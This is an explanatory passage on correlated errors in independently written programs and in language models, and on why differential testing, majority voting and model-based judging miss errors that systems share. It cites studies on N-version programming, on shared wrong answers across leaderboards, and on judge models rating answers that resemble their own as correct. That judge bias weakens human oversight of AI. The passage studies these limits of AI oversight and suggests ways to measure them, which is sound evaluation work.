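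Most of the faulty programs contained the same error. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs reject them.

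Changing the programming language or the agent did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 1,128 pairs of programs, 121 (11 per cent) failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of these pairs combined programs from different agent systems. If a pair's wrong outputs also matched, comparing the two programs would have revealed none of their failures.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. A second or third system can therefore be useful even when the systems' errors are far from independent.

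### How many errors comparison hides

Suppose two systems each give wrong answers on 5 per cent of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 per cent of inputs. If the second system is wrong on 60 per cent of the inputs that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 3 per cent, twelve times as many.

The systems may still give different wrong answers. The hidden share is the probability that the second system gives the same wrong answer, given that the first is wrong:

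hidden share = P(second wrong | first wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong).

Differential testing misses an error when both systems give the same wrong answer. The share of inputs with such an error is the first system's error rate times the chance that the second system gives the same wrong answer when the first is wrong. The questions in the table have one correct and three wrong options, so two wrong answers chosen at random match a third of the time.

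| Second system wrong when first is wrong | Same answer when both are wrong | Hidden share | Inputs with an invisible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 33% | 1.7% | 0.08% |
| 60% | 33% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 1.8% |
| 60% | 97% | 58% | 2.9% |

In the third row, the systems agree on 94.8 per cent of inputs. Both are right on 93 per cent, and both give the same wrong answer on 1.8 per cent. About 1.9 per cent of their agreements are therefore wrong, roughly 20 times the share when errors are independent.

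A similar calculation applies to individual program faults. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, includes an analysis by Susan Brilliant and Knight of a fault that affects a share p of inputs. Let r be the share of those failures for which the other program gives the same wrong output. A tester who always knew the right answer would need 1/p random tests on average to notice the fault. Comparing two programs takes at most

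1 / [(1 − r)p]

tests on average. If p is one in 10,000, this is 20,000 tests for r = 0.5 and 100,000 for r = 0.9, but if r is 1, the wait can be endless. In the 27 programs, faults with completely identical failures were very rare. It was much more common for two faults to produce the same wrong output on some inputs and to fail separately on others, so extra testing would eventually expose them.

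As testers compare two programs and fix the faults that cause disagreements, faults that always produce the same wrong output in both make up a growing share of those that remain. Two programs that have stopped disagreeing may therefore be less independent than they were at the start.

### Wrong answers that language models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm.

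| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

To calculate the hidden share, a tester has to multiply these percentages by how often the second model is wrong when the first one is wrong.

The random baseline assumes that a model that answers incorrectly is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, which is seldom true. If one wrong option is especially plausible, two unrelated models may both choose it. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions, and on 160 of them every model's answer differed from the key. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option that the key marked wrong. In six of these cases, the key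 was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, but near-unanimous disagreement with a key is a good reason to check it.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects the agreement between models for their accuracy, since two good models often agree simply because both are right. Its measure, CAPA, adapts Cohen's kappa. The observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option. The expected agreement is the same probability for independent models that have the same accuracies and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree on 85 per cent, CAPA is about 0.57.

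Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar among the more capable models. Similar mistakes also affect language models used as judges. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent.

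Later studies also found many shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but it was not possible to tell which one from the vote.

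In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. On average, 65.9 per cent of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24 per cent when all five came from one model.

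In this study, stronger models had more distinctive failures, the opposite of what Kim and Goel and their colleagues found. But this study measured whether models failed the same test, while theirs measured whether models chose the same wrong option, and the tasks also differed. It is therefore unsafe to assume that errors always become more alike as models improve, or that any of these percentages hold for a pair of models that hasn't been measured.

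### Data, architecture, distillation and developer

Language models are trained on overlapping text, so they may learn the same errors. Models with the same architecture may also generalise in similar ways. Distillation can pass a teacher model's mistakes to its student, and one developer may use the same data and training methods for several models.

Kim and colleagues found that pairs of HuggingFace models with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer 7.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. Having the same developer added 6.6 points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. These are correlations, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues measured how much training data the models shared. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of the trend, and that it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.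 Using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to make the errors diverge.

Models from different companies may not make errors independently. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

### Faults that a new version inherits

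Developers often build a new version by training the old one further, so the new version starts with the old one's mistakes. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which can process images, and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer in 97 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues consider this consistent with Llama 3.2 90B being based on a related text-only model.

Two versions of a system can agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement shows only that the behaviour has not changed. In the earlier example of an update tested on 1,000 questions, the old version made 100 mistakes, the new one made 80, and both were wrong on 50. If they gave the same wrong answer to 45 of those 50, a tester who judged only the changed answers would miss 45 of the new version's 80 mistakes.

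### Finding errors on which the systems agree

A reference model from another developer avoids faults that come from the old version's own training. Similarly, comparing separately written deep learning libraries exposed faults that comparing a CPU with a GPU missed. On Helm, however, changing the developer would lower the rate of identical wrong answers by only about two points. It is better to choose a reference by measuring the hidden share of several candidates on questions with known answers.

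Comparing a new model with an older version can reveal mistakes introduced during later training, but the older version will share any that were there from the start. A weak older model also creates extra work, because testers have to check the disagreements it causes. If it is wrong on 20 per cent of inputs and the new model is wrong on 5 per cent, the two will disagree on at least 15 per cent of inputs where the new model is right.

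Metamorphic checks need no second system. For the missile programs, Paul Ammann and Knight moved every radar point by 0.01, a distance they assumed was within the radar's margin of error. They tried this on inputs that triggered seven known faults. For four, the program almost never failed on the moved points, so comparing its outputs before and after the move would usually have exposed the error. For another fault, it still failed 98 per cent of the time. Rewording a question for a language model has the same weakness, because the model may repeat a firmly learned misconception however the question is worded.

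The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements against reliable sources. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate among all agreements is probably below 1 per cent. If it contains six, the rate is probably between about 0.7 and 4.3 per cent. The tester can also count the errors among the disagreements, and then estimate what share of all errors the comparison misses. People or trusted records must supply the correct answers, because a judge model may accept a mistake that it would have made itself.

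A sample of 300 will usually miss rare errors. Testers can take extra samples from topics where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as drug doses, but they should analyse these separately so they don't distort the overall estimate.
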